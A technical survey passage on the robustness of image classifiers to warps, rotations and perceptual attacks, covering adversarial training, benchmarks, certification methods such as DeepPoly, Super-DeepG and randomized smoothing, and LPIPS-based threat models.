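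$$\min_{\alpha}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_iL_i-\alpha_jL_j)^2\big],\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\alpha_i=1,\quad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i]=r .$$

This keeps the four weighted losses close to one another, so that a strong attack can't dominate the training. A larger $r$ puts more weight on the attacks and less on unaltered images.

The published attack scores are presumably shares of the images that each network classifies correctly before the attack, as the paper states for a related experiment. They can't be shares of the whole test set, because one network is listed with 56.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 82.5% under flow attacks, and an attack can always leave an image unchanged. The table converts the scores to shares of the whole test set by multiplying them by the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Each attack score averages several attack strengths.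 For all the trained networks, training included pixel changes of up to 16/255.

| CIFAR-10 training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Flow attack | Whole-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.4% | 0.7% | 8.5% | 52.4% |
| Equal weights | 56.4% | 36.2% | 46.5% | 29.0% |
| Pareto, $r=3.7$ | 79.7% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 53.8% |
| Pareto, $r=4.0$ | 71.7% | 45.4% | 58.1% | 42.8% |

After conversion, Pareto training beats equal weights by a wider margin than in the published scores, and $r=3.7$ beats $r=4.0$ in every column, although the paper ranks $r=4.0$ slightly higher. Pareto training's advantage depends on using the strong pixel attack in training. With a milder one, the published attack scores for equal and Pareto weights differ by less than two points. The figures in the whole-image column again come from a gradient search, and a grid search would probably give lower ones.

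### Benchmarks with several attacks

A network trained on the same attack used to test it may not be robust to other attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore assembled ImageNet-UA, a suite of attacks that the network doesn't meet in training, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to these attacks, and that the usual $L_\infty$ test measures only a narrow part of robustness.

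*MultiRobustBench* (2023) later included the elastic attack, which smooths a flow before applying it. This leaderboard ranks defences on nine types of attack, including stAdv and the three pixel norms $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, at 20 strengths each, so the ranking doesn't depend on one arbitrary budget. A single overall rank can still hide a weakness against warps, so a tester concerned with them needs to see the stAdv and elastic results separately. Two of the listed defences train on images within an LPIPS budget, without using a flow field.

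Some newer work uses warps for purposes other than testing robustness to warps. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) attack image classifiers and multimodal language models with pixel changes inside an $L_\infty$ budget. They compute these changes on a substitute network, using copies of the image warped to simulate different viewpoints, so that the changes also work on networks the attacker can't inspect. In one test, these copies raised the success rate against another network from 13.7% to 49.3%, while elastic warps raised it to only 23.0%. The final image contains pixel noise but no warp, so a model that resists this attack could still fail on a slight rotation.

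The defended networks in the tables above date from 2017 to 2023, and their scores don't predict how a large pretrained model or a vision-language model responds to warps. The rotation test is easy to run on such a model because it needs only the model's answers. Ten random transformations of 100 images take 1,000 queries, and the full grid takes 77,500. Applying one precomputed flow to every image also takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues fooled standard ImageNet networks up to 99.24% of the time with a single fixed perturbation, which could be a flow, a pattern of pixel noise or both.

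### What to report

When the creators of AutoAttack re-tested published defences against pixel changes, almost all turned out to be weaker than their developers had reported, as *RobustBench* notes. Flow attacks have more settings and no equally standard suite, so readers need enough detail to judge whether the attack was strong. A report on robustness to deformations should state:

- The budget and its units. For flows, this means the maximum displacement and the smoothness bound in pixels, with the image size. For whole-image movements, it means the range of angles and shifts, the interpolation method and the fill at the borders. The report should also state whether the budget aims to keep the label or to keep the change invisible.
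- The distribution of distortions, with accuracy at several budgets.
- The effort behind the search: the number of steps, the number of random restarts and the size of any grid. If one run finds an existing failure 30% of the time, ten independent runs find it 97% of the time. The tester should double the steps and restarts once and report how far the accuracy falls.
- The adaptive attack. It has to include every processing step between the image file and the label, and the report should explain how the attack handles steps that are random or have no gradient.
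- The order of combined attacks. One network in *Joint Adversarial Training* scored 53.1% when the attack warped the image before changing pixel values, but 48.5% in the reverse order.
- The accuracy on unaltered images, and whether the accuracy under attack is a share of all images or only of those that the network first got right.

A short report with invented figures might read: "We tested the classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels. It correctly classified 90% of all images without an attack and 61% under flows with $\delta\le0.5$ and $\gamma\le0.1$. The attack used 100 steps and 10 restarts on the full system, including its resizing step. Doubling both the steps and the restarts lowered accuracy to 60%. Among successful attacks, the median maximum displacement was 0.31 pixels and the 90th percentile was 0.47. Accuracy was 48% under a separate grid search over 775 rotations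 and shifts, up to 10 degrees and 2 pixels, with black fill."

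## Proving that bounded deformations cannot change the answer

An attack that finds no misclassified warp may have missed one, however many steps and restarts the tester allowed. Ruoss and colleagues give an example in which this must have happened. Their attack couldn't fool an MNIST network on one digit with displacements of up to 0.3 pixels, but an exact solver also failed to prove that the network was safe within that limit. In this setting the solver, given enough time, fails only when there is a flow that fools the network.

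A certificate guarantees that a particular network gives a particular image the same label under every flow in the budget, including flows that no attack would find. It doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, or that people would agree with it for every warp. A missing certificate is only weak evidence of a fault, because most methods analyze a larger set of images than the flows can produce, and one of the extra images may block the proof.

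### From displacements to pixel ranges

Ruoss and colleagues begin with the limit on displacement. If a pixel can take its value from anywhere within a small region around it, its brightness has a lowest and a highest possible value. Between four neighbouring pixels, bilinear interpolation has the form

$$A+Bu+Cv+Duv,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical position. With $u$ fixed, this is a straight line in $v$, and the other way round, so the extremes always lie on the edge of the region. For a square region they lie at the corners of the pieces into which the pixel grid cuts it, and a program only has to check a handful of points. A circular region takes more work, because an extreme can lie partway along the arc, and finding it means solving an equation of degree four.

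Their main experiments use the square, which limits horizontal and vertical displacement separately. A limit of 0.5 pixels therefore allows diagonal vectors up to 0.71 pixels long, so the certificate covers slightly more than a maximum displacement $\delta$ of 0.5.

For a greyscale image, these ranges are exact as long as neighbouring pixels can move independently, because each combination of values within them comes from some flow. In a colour image, each pixel's three channels share one flow vector, so the ranges also include colours that no flow can produce. Ruoss and colleagues tried to estimate the resulting loss of precision by sampling 10,000 flows, and the sampled ranges covered about 99% of the computed ones. That comparison checks the ends of the ranges but can't detect impossible colours inside them, so the true loss of precision could be much larger.

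### A two-pixel example

The next step is to pass the ranges through the network. Ruoss and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that has two neighbouring pixels as its inputs, with values $x_0=0$ and $x_1=0.5$. With $\delta=0.5$, the value of $x_0$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, and that of $x_1$ anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The network computes

$$h_1=\max(2x_0-x_1+0.25,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(x_1-x_0+0.125,\,0),$$

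and gives the correct class a score of $h_2-h_1$ and the wrong class a score of $-2h_1$. On the unaltered image the scores are 0.625 and 0.

The simplest method computes a range for each quantity in turn. $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and $h_2$ between 0.125 and 0.875, so the correct score could be as low as −0.375 and the wrong one as high as 0. This proves nothing. But the two extremes can't occur together, because one needs $h_1=0.5$ and the other needs $h_1=0$. Subtracting the scores before inserting the ranges avoids the problem:

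$$(h_2-h_1)-(-2h_1)=h_1+h_2\;\ge\;x_1-x_0+0.125\;\ge\;0.25-0.25+0.125=0.125.$$

The margin is always positive, so no allowed flow can change the label. DeepPoly, the verifier that Ruoss and colleagues build on, tracks linear relations like these throughout a network.

If $h_2$ has $-0.125$ in place of $+0.125$, the same argument gives a margin of at least $-0.125$, which does not prove that the answer stays the same. This bound comes from a case in which $x_0$ takes its value from half a pixel to the right while its neighbour takes its value from half a pixel to the left. A smoothness bound of $\gamma=0.25$ rules out this case because it lets the two displacements differ by at most a quarter of a pixel.

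The smoothness bound limits displacements, however, and the network's inputs are brightness values. Ruoss and colleagues connect the two with linear bounds. If $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal displacements of the two pixels, then every allowed flow satisfies

$$x_0\le0.125+0.25a,\qquad x_1\ge0.5+0.5b,$$

and the margin is at least

$$x_1-x_0-0.125\;\ge\;0.25+0.5b-0.25a\;=\;0.25+0.25b+0.25(b-a).$$

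If $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the smallest value is still −0.125. If they may differ by at most 0.25, the smallest value is $0.25-0.125-0.0625=0.0625$, and the certificate succeeds. For a real image, a linear program does the same calculation with all the pixels and their neighbours.

The harder network is robust even without the smoothness bound, because $h_1+h_2$ is at least 0.125 over the whole range of pixel values. The proof failed because it replaced $h_1$ with its lowest value, zero, although $h_1$ is 0.5 at the point where the bound reached −0.125. The exact solver avoids this kind of error but takes longer to run.

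### Certified rates and their cost

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset. The table compares DeepPoly with the mixed-integer linear programming solver, which had five minutes per image. They trained the small MNIST network against flow attacks, and it has 97.5% accuracy on unaltered digits. The medium-sized CIFAR-10 network was trained with a method designed to make proofs about pixel noise easier, and its accuracy is only 43.6%.

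| Budget | MNIST: DeepPoly | MNIST: solver | CIFAR-10: DeepPoly | CIFAR-10: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta=0.3$, no smoothness bound | 51% | 97% | 51% | 56% |
| $\delta=0.3$, $\gamma=0.1$ | 78% | 98% | 53% | 60% |
| $\delta=0.5$, no smoothness bound | 0% | 76% | 29% | 34% |
| $\delta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.1$ | 7% | 85% | 30% | 42% |
| $\delta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.001$ | 35% | 89% | 33% | 48% |

Several of the CIFAR-10 rates are higher than the network's accuracy, so they can't be percentages of all test images that are both classified correctly and certified. They are presumably percentages of the correctly classified images, in which case 42% corresponds to about 18% of the test set.

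The last row also covers much less than its $\delta$ suggests. With $\gamma=0.001$, the displacements of opposite corners of a 32-by-32 image can differ by at most 0.062 pixels in each direction, so the budget allows little except shifting the whole image by up to half a pixel. The rows with $\gamma=0.1$ are more informative about warps.

At $\delta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, DeepPoly took about 10 seconds per digit, and the solver took 77 seconds. On the CIFAR-10 network they took 94 and 353 seconds. The largest network, a ResNet with 108,000 neurons, needed nearly 20 minutes per image with the solver at $\delta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.1$. The certified rate was 89%, but the ResNet's accuracy was only 27.7%. Ruoss and colleagues didn't certify any ImageNet networks because they knew of none that was both accurate and easy enough to certify, although computing the pixel ranges for images that large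 takes only a fraction of a second.

### Why rotations are hard for this method

In a rotation, neighbouring displacements differ by the same amount everywhere in the image, and even a 10-degree rotation needs a $\gamma$ of only 0.17. Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for rotations, partly because they mistakenly believe that a singularity at the centre forces $\gamma$ to be large.

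The obstacle is how large $\delta$ must be to cover larger rotations. In the corners of a 32-by-32 image, the larger component of the displacement reaches 0.5 pixels at a rotation of 1.8 degrees and 2.9 pixels at 10 degrees. A budget of $\delta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$ includes every rotation up to 1.8 degrees, except at border pixels that would take their value from outside the image, which the method excludes. Covering a rotation of 10 degrees would require a $\delta$ almost six times as large, and that budget would also include a vast number of flows that aren't rotations.

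### Certifying a range of angles

If the attacker can only rotate the image, every pixel value depends only on the angle. Testing a grid of angles, as Engstrom and colleagues did, leaves the angles in between unchecked. DeepG, a 2019 method by Balunović and colleagues, covers those angles too. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a version fast enough for larger images.

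1. Divide the range of angles into short intervals, for example of one degree.
2. Rotate the image by a few sample angles within an interval. Ten are usually enough.
3. For each pixel, find the straight line that lies below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap, and another line above them.
4. Between the samples, the true value might still cross a line. Bound how fast the gap can change with the angle, and move the line outwards far enough to be safe. If the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree and the program checks it every 0.1 degrees, a margin of 0.01 is enough.
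5. Pass the lines through the network with a standard verifier. The image counts as certified only if every interval passes.

Short intervals matter most for certification. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, verification certified 86 of 100 digits with six-degree intervals and 98 with one-degree intervals. Those 98 were all the digits that the network classified correctly.

On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, with a network that classified 74 of them correctly. DeepG certified the same number but took about 40 minutes per image, compared with 1.9 seconds for Super-DeepG. Part of this difference comes from hardware, since Super-DeepG runs on a graphics processor and DeepG doesn't. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, with a network that hadn't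 been trained against geometric changes. The fastest rival method certified at most 10% before it ran out of memory.

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that find the runway when an aircraft lands. For this use, they reject methods whose guarantees hold only with high probability. Super-DeepG does not yet fully meet their goal, because it certifies classifiers and finding a runway is an object-detection task.

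### Proof by majority vote

All these methods analyse the network's internal calculations, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most such methods work only for models much smaller than those in practical use. Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's answers, so it applies to any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

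For rotations, suppose that the random angles are spread evenly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and that a share $p_A$ of the copies gets the leading label and $p_B$ the runner-up. If the attacker first rotates the image by $\theta$, the range of angles shifts by $\theta$. A share $\theta/2\lambda$ of the old angles drops out and an equal share of new ones comes in. In the worst case, every copy that drops out had the leading label and every new one has the runner-up's. The leader still wins if

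$$p_A-\frac{\theta}{2\lambda}>p_B+\frac{\theta}{2\lambda},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad\theta<\lambda\,(p_A-p_B).$$

With $\lambda=30^\circ$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the label is safe for any rotation below 24 degrees. If the random numbers instead come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a similar argument protects against every change of parameters whose Euclidean length is below

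$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The true shares are unknown, so a program estimates them from a sample. As *Position* (2025) sets out, it then uses a lower confidence limit for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$.

### Rotating an image twice

The argument for rotations assumes that turning an image by 15 degrees and then by 10 gives the same result as turning it once by 25. With interpolation this isn't true, because the second rotation blurs an already blurred image. The difference matters because a deployed system receives only the attacker's rotated image.

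*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) smooths over a transformation's parameters when repeated transformations combine exactly, as shifts by whole pixels do with a mirrored border. Rotation and scaling don't combine exactly, so for these it uses pixel noise instead. For rotation, it rotates the image by many closely spaced angles and uses ordinary smoothing to certify an $L_2$ radius around each result. It then proves an upper limit on the $L_2$ distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest rotated image it checked. If this limit is smaller than every certified radius, no angle in the range can change the classifier's answer. The certified range can include rotations whose $L_2$ distance from the original image is much larger than any single certified radius.

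On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 70.6% of test images for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for up to 30 degrees. They certified 80.8% for shifts of up to 20 pixels, with the mirrored border, and 58.8% for resizing by up to 30%. On ImageNet they certified 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees, which they believe was the first meaningful certificate of this kind on a dataset that large.

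The ImageNet proof required giving up some accuracy. Under the strongest rotation attacks tested, an undefended network classified 37.0% of images correctly, about the same as the smoothed classifier's 37.8%. Under scaling attacks, the undefended network scored higher, at 49.8% against 36.4%. A stronger attack might lower the undefended network's scores, but the certified part of the smoothed classifier's score can fall only through a statistical error.

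Later smoothing methods mostly widened the range of transformations that could be certified. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies some that TSS can't handle, such as zoom blur and pixelation, but does slightly worse than TSS on rotation and scaling. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports accuracy comparable to the best methods of the time.

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10, partly because it certifies something easier. It adds the random angle to the attacker's angle and rotates the original image once by the total. Its certificate therefore applies to a system that still has the original image, and doesn't account for a second interpolation.

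| Method | Guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10, up to 10° | Larger photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | Deterministic | 98% (30°) | 65% | 18% (TinyImageNet, 5°) |
| TSS | Probabilistic | 97.4% (50°) | 70.6% | 30.4% (ImageNet, 30°) |
| DeformRS | Probabilistic, one rotation of the original | 96.9% (30°) | 91.8% | 39% (ImageNet, 10°) |

The networks and test images also differ, so the table can't serve as a ranking of the methods. Published comparisons can be misleading too. Alfarra and colleagues list DeepG at 87.8% on CIFAR-10, only four points below their own method, DeformRS. The DeepG figure is apparently a share of correctly classified images, whereas the DeformRS figure is a share of all images. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, DeepG certified 65 of the 74 images that the network classified correctly, or 87.8%.

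### What the probability refers to

Both smoothing methods allow a 0.1% chance, for each image, that random sampling will cause an unsafe image to be certified. Over 500 test images, that means up to 0.5 false certificates on average. This hardly matters for comparing classifiers, but the guarantee is too weak for a runway detector. The deployed system must also run the same vote for every image it classifies, and it can only estimate the result, because calculating the exact vote shares would require infinitely many copies.

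DeformRS uses 100,000 copies per image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between this number, the chance of a false certificate and the chance of failing to certify a robust image. The certifiable radius grows slowly with the number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate allowed, the radius is at most about $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies and about $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000.

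### Smoothing a dense flow

Alfarra and colleagues also smooth over complete flow fields, by adding independent random noise to every displacement vector. The certificate then limits the Euclidean length of the whole flow,

$$\sqrt{\sum_p\|f_p\|^2}\le R.$$

On CIFAR-10, 60% of images were certified at $R=2$ pixels. This budget allows one pixel to move by 2 pixels, but if all 1,024 pixels move equally, each can move by only 0.0625 pixels.

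A larger radius would need more noise. A two-pixel shift of the whole image has a length of 64, and with 100,000 copies the radius can't exceed $3.8\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to be about 17 pixels. Moving every pixel independently by that much would scramble a 32-by-32-pixel image so badly that no classifier could recognise the copies. If the noise is instead applied to two parameters that shift the whole image, $\sigma$ only has to be about half a pixel.

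Ruoss and colleagues certify against deformations with a limit on how far each pixel can move, rather than on the total length of the displacements. At $\delta=0.5$, all the pixels can move by half a pixel at once, which is eight times as far as the dense version of DeformRS allows for a uniform shift, but no single pixel can move by 2 pixels. They can also include a smoothness bound, which a limit on total length can't replace.

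Alfarra and colleagues also tried a compromise, describing the flow by eight numbers that control only its broadest waves. They certified about 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.2 in those numbers. The certificate covers smooth bending that no rotation or shift could produce, but a tester who wants the limit as a $\delta$ or $\gamma$ in pixels must calculate it from the waves.

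## Learned and task-based distances

A certificate against flows doesn't cover added noise, or vice versa. A tester who wants one budget for both needs a distance that works on any two images, however the attacker produced the second one. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares a neural network's responses to the two images. Projected Displacement, a newer proposal, measures how far an alteration moves an image towards pictures of other classes.

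### The LPIPS formula

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS in 2018. It runs the two images being compared through a network already trained to classify photographs, usually AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. Each activation is the response of one channel, which detects a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge.

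1. At every position, scale the list of activations to length 1.
2. Subtract one image's scaled activations from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight.
3. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x})=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(a^l_{hw}(x)-a^l_{hw}(\hat{x})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

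Here $a^l_{hw}$ is the scaled list at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid, $w_l$ holds the channel weights, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The weights come from a large set of human judgments in which people saw an image and two distorted versions of it and chose the one closer to the original.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels with weights of 1, and the activations at some position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After scaling, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared differences add up to 0.08. If the activations had instead doubled to (6, 8), the scaled activations would be identical and the difference zero.

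Not all values reported as LPIPS use this formula. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS as a threat metric but omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the total. Its usual budget of 0.5 is therefore 0.25 before the root. Taking the root of the two averages reported earlier for stAdv images, 0.021 and 0.1595, would give about 0.14 and 0.40, and omitting the weights would change them further.

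The AlexNet version of the distance compares activations from five layers. If a distance of 0.5 is spread evenly over all layers and positions, the activation vector at each position turns by about 13 degrees. Such a turn is hard to picture as a change to a photograph, unlike a one-pixel displacement.

### Noise and warps under one budget

LPIPS doesn't use a flow field, so it treats a warp like any other alteration. Faint noise changes many pixel values but has little effect on most of the patterns that the network detects. A small warp moves those patterns slightly, and the network's pooling layers can hide the movement. For example, if a pooling layer keeps only the strongest response in each block of four positions, moving an edge from the third position to the second doesn't change the layer's output for that block.

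If the edge crosses into the next block, both blocks change. LPIPS still compares the same grid positions in both images, so it tolerates only some shifts. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) describes several later metrics designed to tolerate small shifts, including one Ghildyal and Liu built by modifying the LPIPS network.

Laidlaw and colleagues generated images with five attacks: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, stAdv, one that changes colours (ReColorAdv), and one that changes JPEG compression coefficients. The pixel norms gave very different distances for the five attacks, but the LPIPS distances were similar. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an attack with an LPIPS budget fooled the classifier on nearly all the photographs vulnerable to the $L_2$ attack or stAdv. The sets of photographs vulnerable to these two attacks overlapped only partly.

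That result concerns which photographs are vulnerable and doesn't show that the warps themselves lie within the LPIPS budget. On CIFAR-10, the images from the unseen attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, more than twice the 0.5 budget that Laidlaw and colleagues used for their LPIPS attacks.

### Searching within an LPIPS budget

With a pixel norm, a formula gives the most damaging small step. LPIPS makes this harder, because the size of a step depends on how the network responds to it. Let $\phi(x)$ be all the scaled activations in one long list, and $J$ the matrix of their slopes with respect to the pixel values. If $g$ is the gradient of the adversarial margin, which the attacker wants to increase, the best small step is proportional to

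$$(J^\top J)^{-1}g .$$

If two pixels affect the classifier equally but LPIPS is twice as sensitive to the first, the formula moves the second four times as far. The attack therefore favours changes that barely affect the LPIPS distance, including any that people would see clearly.

Laidlaw and colleagues approximate this step in their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), because the matrix is far too large to invert. Their second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

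$$\text{margin}(\hat{x})-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,\hat{x})-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $d$ is their LPIPS distance and the margin is positive when a wrong label wins. Unlike the flow loss in stAdv, this penalty is zero everywhere inside the budget. The search starts with $\lambda=0.01$ and multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the budget, up to 100. If the image is still outside at the end, the program moves it back in.

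When an adversarial image exceeds the LPIPS budget, the method used to bring it back within the budget affects the measured accuracy. One method moves the image in a straight line towards the original, while another uses the gradient of LPIPS to find a closer allowed image. For the same ImageNet-100 classifier and a budget of 0.5, accuracy under PPGD was 45.2% with the first method and 28.7% with the second. LPA was much stronger, reducing accuracy to 4.2% and 2.4% respectively.

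LPIPS distance also depends on the network used to compute it. AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large as a ResNet-50 does, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 when they computed the distance with the classifier under attack. For tests they always used AlexNet, because computing the distance with each classifier would allow a different set of images for each one.

### Visibility at different budgets

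Laidlaw and colleagues measured how visible each attack is by showing people on Amazon Mechanical Turk an original photograph and its altered version, in random order. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and participants said whether the two were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

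| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ (2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| $L_2$ | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs that participants called different. For each attack and budget, Laidlaw and colleagues compared this share with the average LPIPS distance. The correlation was 0.94 when AlexNet was the measuring network. LPIPS correlated with visibility better than $L_2$ did, even when the measuring network was untrained.

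This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank whole attacks by visibility, but weaker evidence about a single photograph, because the correlation uses averages. The table also shows that attacks with the same LPIPS budget can differ greatly in visibility. At a budget of 0.5, people called 9% of PPGD pairs different but 27% of LPA pairs. After correcting for false alarms on identical pairs, they detected about 5% and 24% of the alterations, respectively. This may be because LPA used more of its budget. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's images as imperceptible, which seems too strong for an attack that viewers detected about a quarter of the time.

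At the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, viewers called 39% of the pairs different, although they never saw the two photographs side by side.

### Training on LPIPS attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA to generate the training images. Training does not include the flow fields of stAdv or the recolouring of ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers in 2020. In the table, "every attack" is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under all the attacks except PPGD and LPA, each applied separately. That leaves four attacks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet-100, which also includes the JPEG attack.

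| Trained on | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: stAdv | CIFAR-10: every attack | ImageNet-100: unaltered | ImageNet-100: stAdv | ImageNet-100: every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 86.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| $L_2$ | 85.0% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 53.9% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 0.6% |
| LPIPS, measured by the classifier itself | 82.4% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 51.3% | 32.5% |
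| LPIPS, measured by AlexNet | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 75.7% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

On ImageNet-100, PAT's accuracy against all five attacks was more than double that of any other training method. Its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on whichever of the four attacks had the highest loss scored 21.4%, almost the same as the first PAT network, but took about four times as long to train. PAT also considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered images, for which standard networks reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on ImageNet-100.

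On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version of PAT reached 64.5% accuracy under stAdv, compared with 53.9% for training on stAdv itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT did better because it trained on larger alterations. When they doubled the stAdv training budget, the stAdv-trained model's accuracy under stAdv rose to 76.1%.

Other results in the paper support this. The fast training attack omits the final step that moves images back inside the budget, so some training images exceed it. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored that step, accuracy under stAdv fell from 46.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy under every attack fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Without that step, lowering the training budget from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced accuracy under stAdv to 10.3%. LPIPS training can protect a network against warps it hasn't seen, but on CIFAR-10 the protection depended heavily on how far the training attack moved images.

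### Two ways to fool a learned distance

LPIPS uses a neural network, so attackers can mislead it as they do classifiers. It can give a large distance to a change that nobody sees, or a small distance to one that alters what the picture shows.

Ghildyal and Liu tested the first kind of failure. They used the same kind of human judgments that set the LPIPS weights, keeping only the 12,227 cases in which everyone agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They then altered the closer image until the metric ranked it as the more distant one. For example, if the distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the attack must raise the first above 0.3 with a change that people don't notice.

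"Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics" tested metrics against FGSM, PGD, an attack that changes a single pixel, and stAdv. Every metric tested was vulnerable, including older formulas such as SSIM. Some of the warped images made by aiming stAdv at LPIPS with AlexNet also fooled other metrics, and adding PGD pixel changes made the images more effective against those metrics. An LPIPS budget can therefore exclude a warp that people don't notice, even though it allows many others.

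In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for pixel changes that maximize the LPIPS distance. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, they pushed nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image above a distance of 0.5, which they treat as the point where people notice a difference. They call a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, but it is almost 13 steps out of 255, and Laidlaw's viewers called 39% of the pairs different at 8 steps. Some of the large LPIPS values may therefore be correct.

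The second failure is more serious for a test within an LPIPS budget, but these experiments don't measure it. An attack such as PPGD searches for changes that affect the classifier a lot but LPIPS only a little. A tester should therefore show the attack's final images to people, even if LPIPS matched human judgments well on images from other attacks.

### An adversarially trained version

R-LPIPS tries to make the distance itself robust. Ghazanfari and colleagues take an original $x$, two distorted versions $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the human preference $h$ between them. While they fit the weights, an attacker changes one of the distorted versions:

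$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\Big(g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\Big).$$

Here $d_w$ is LPIPS with weights $w$, $g_\theta$ is a small network that turns the two distances into a predicted preference, and $\ell$ measures the error of that prediction. Ghazanfari and colleagues use the name R-LPIPS for the version they trained against $L_\infty$ changes.

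They tested both versions against human preferences for six kinds of distorted images. The table shows two kinds on which R-LPIPS improved under attack and one on which it didn't. The scores measure agreement with people. The attack changed $x_0$ by up to 8/255.

| Kind of distortion | LPIPS | LPIPS under attack | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, such as noise and blur | 74.6% | 64.2% | 70.9% | 66.3% |
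| Produced by convolutional networks | 83.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Colourisation | 65.5% | 58.7% | 65.6% | 58.0% |

On the other three kinds, R-LPIPS gained between 1.2 and 4.4 points under this attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but colourisation is an exception. The training attack changed pixel values, so the results don't show whether R-LPIPS also resists warps like those of Ghildyal and Liu.

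Laidlaw's PAT networks were also less accurate on CIFAR-10 when R-LPIPS replaced LPIPS in both attacks, with the budget kept at 0.5. The accuracy of the AlexNet version fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The accuracy of the other PAT network fell from 13.1% to 3.1% under PPGD and from 2.1% to zero under LPA.

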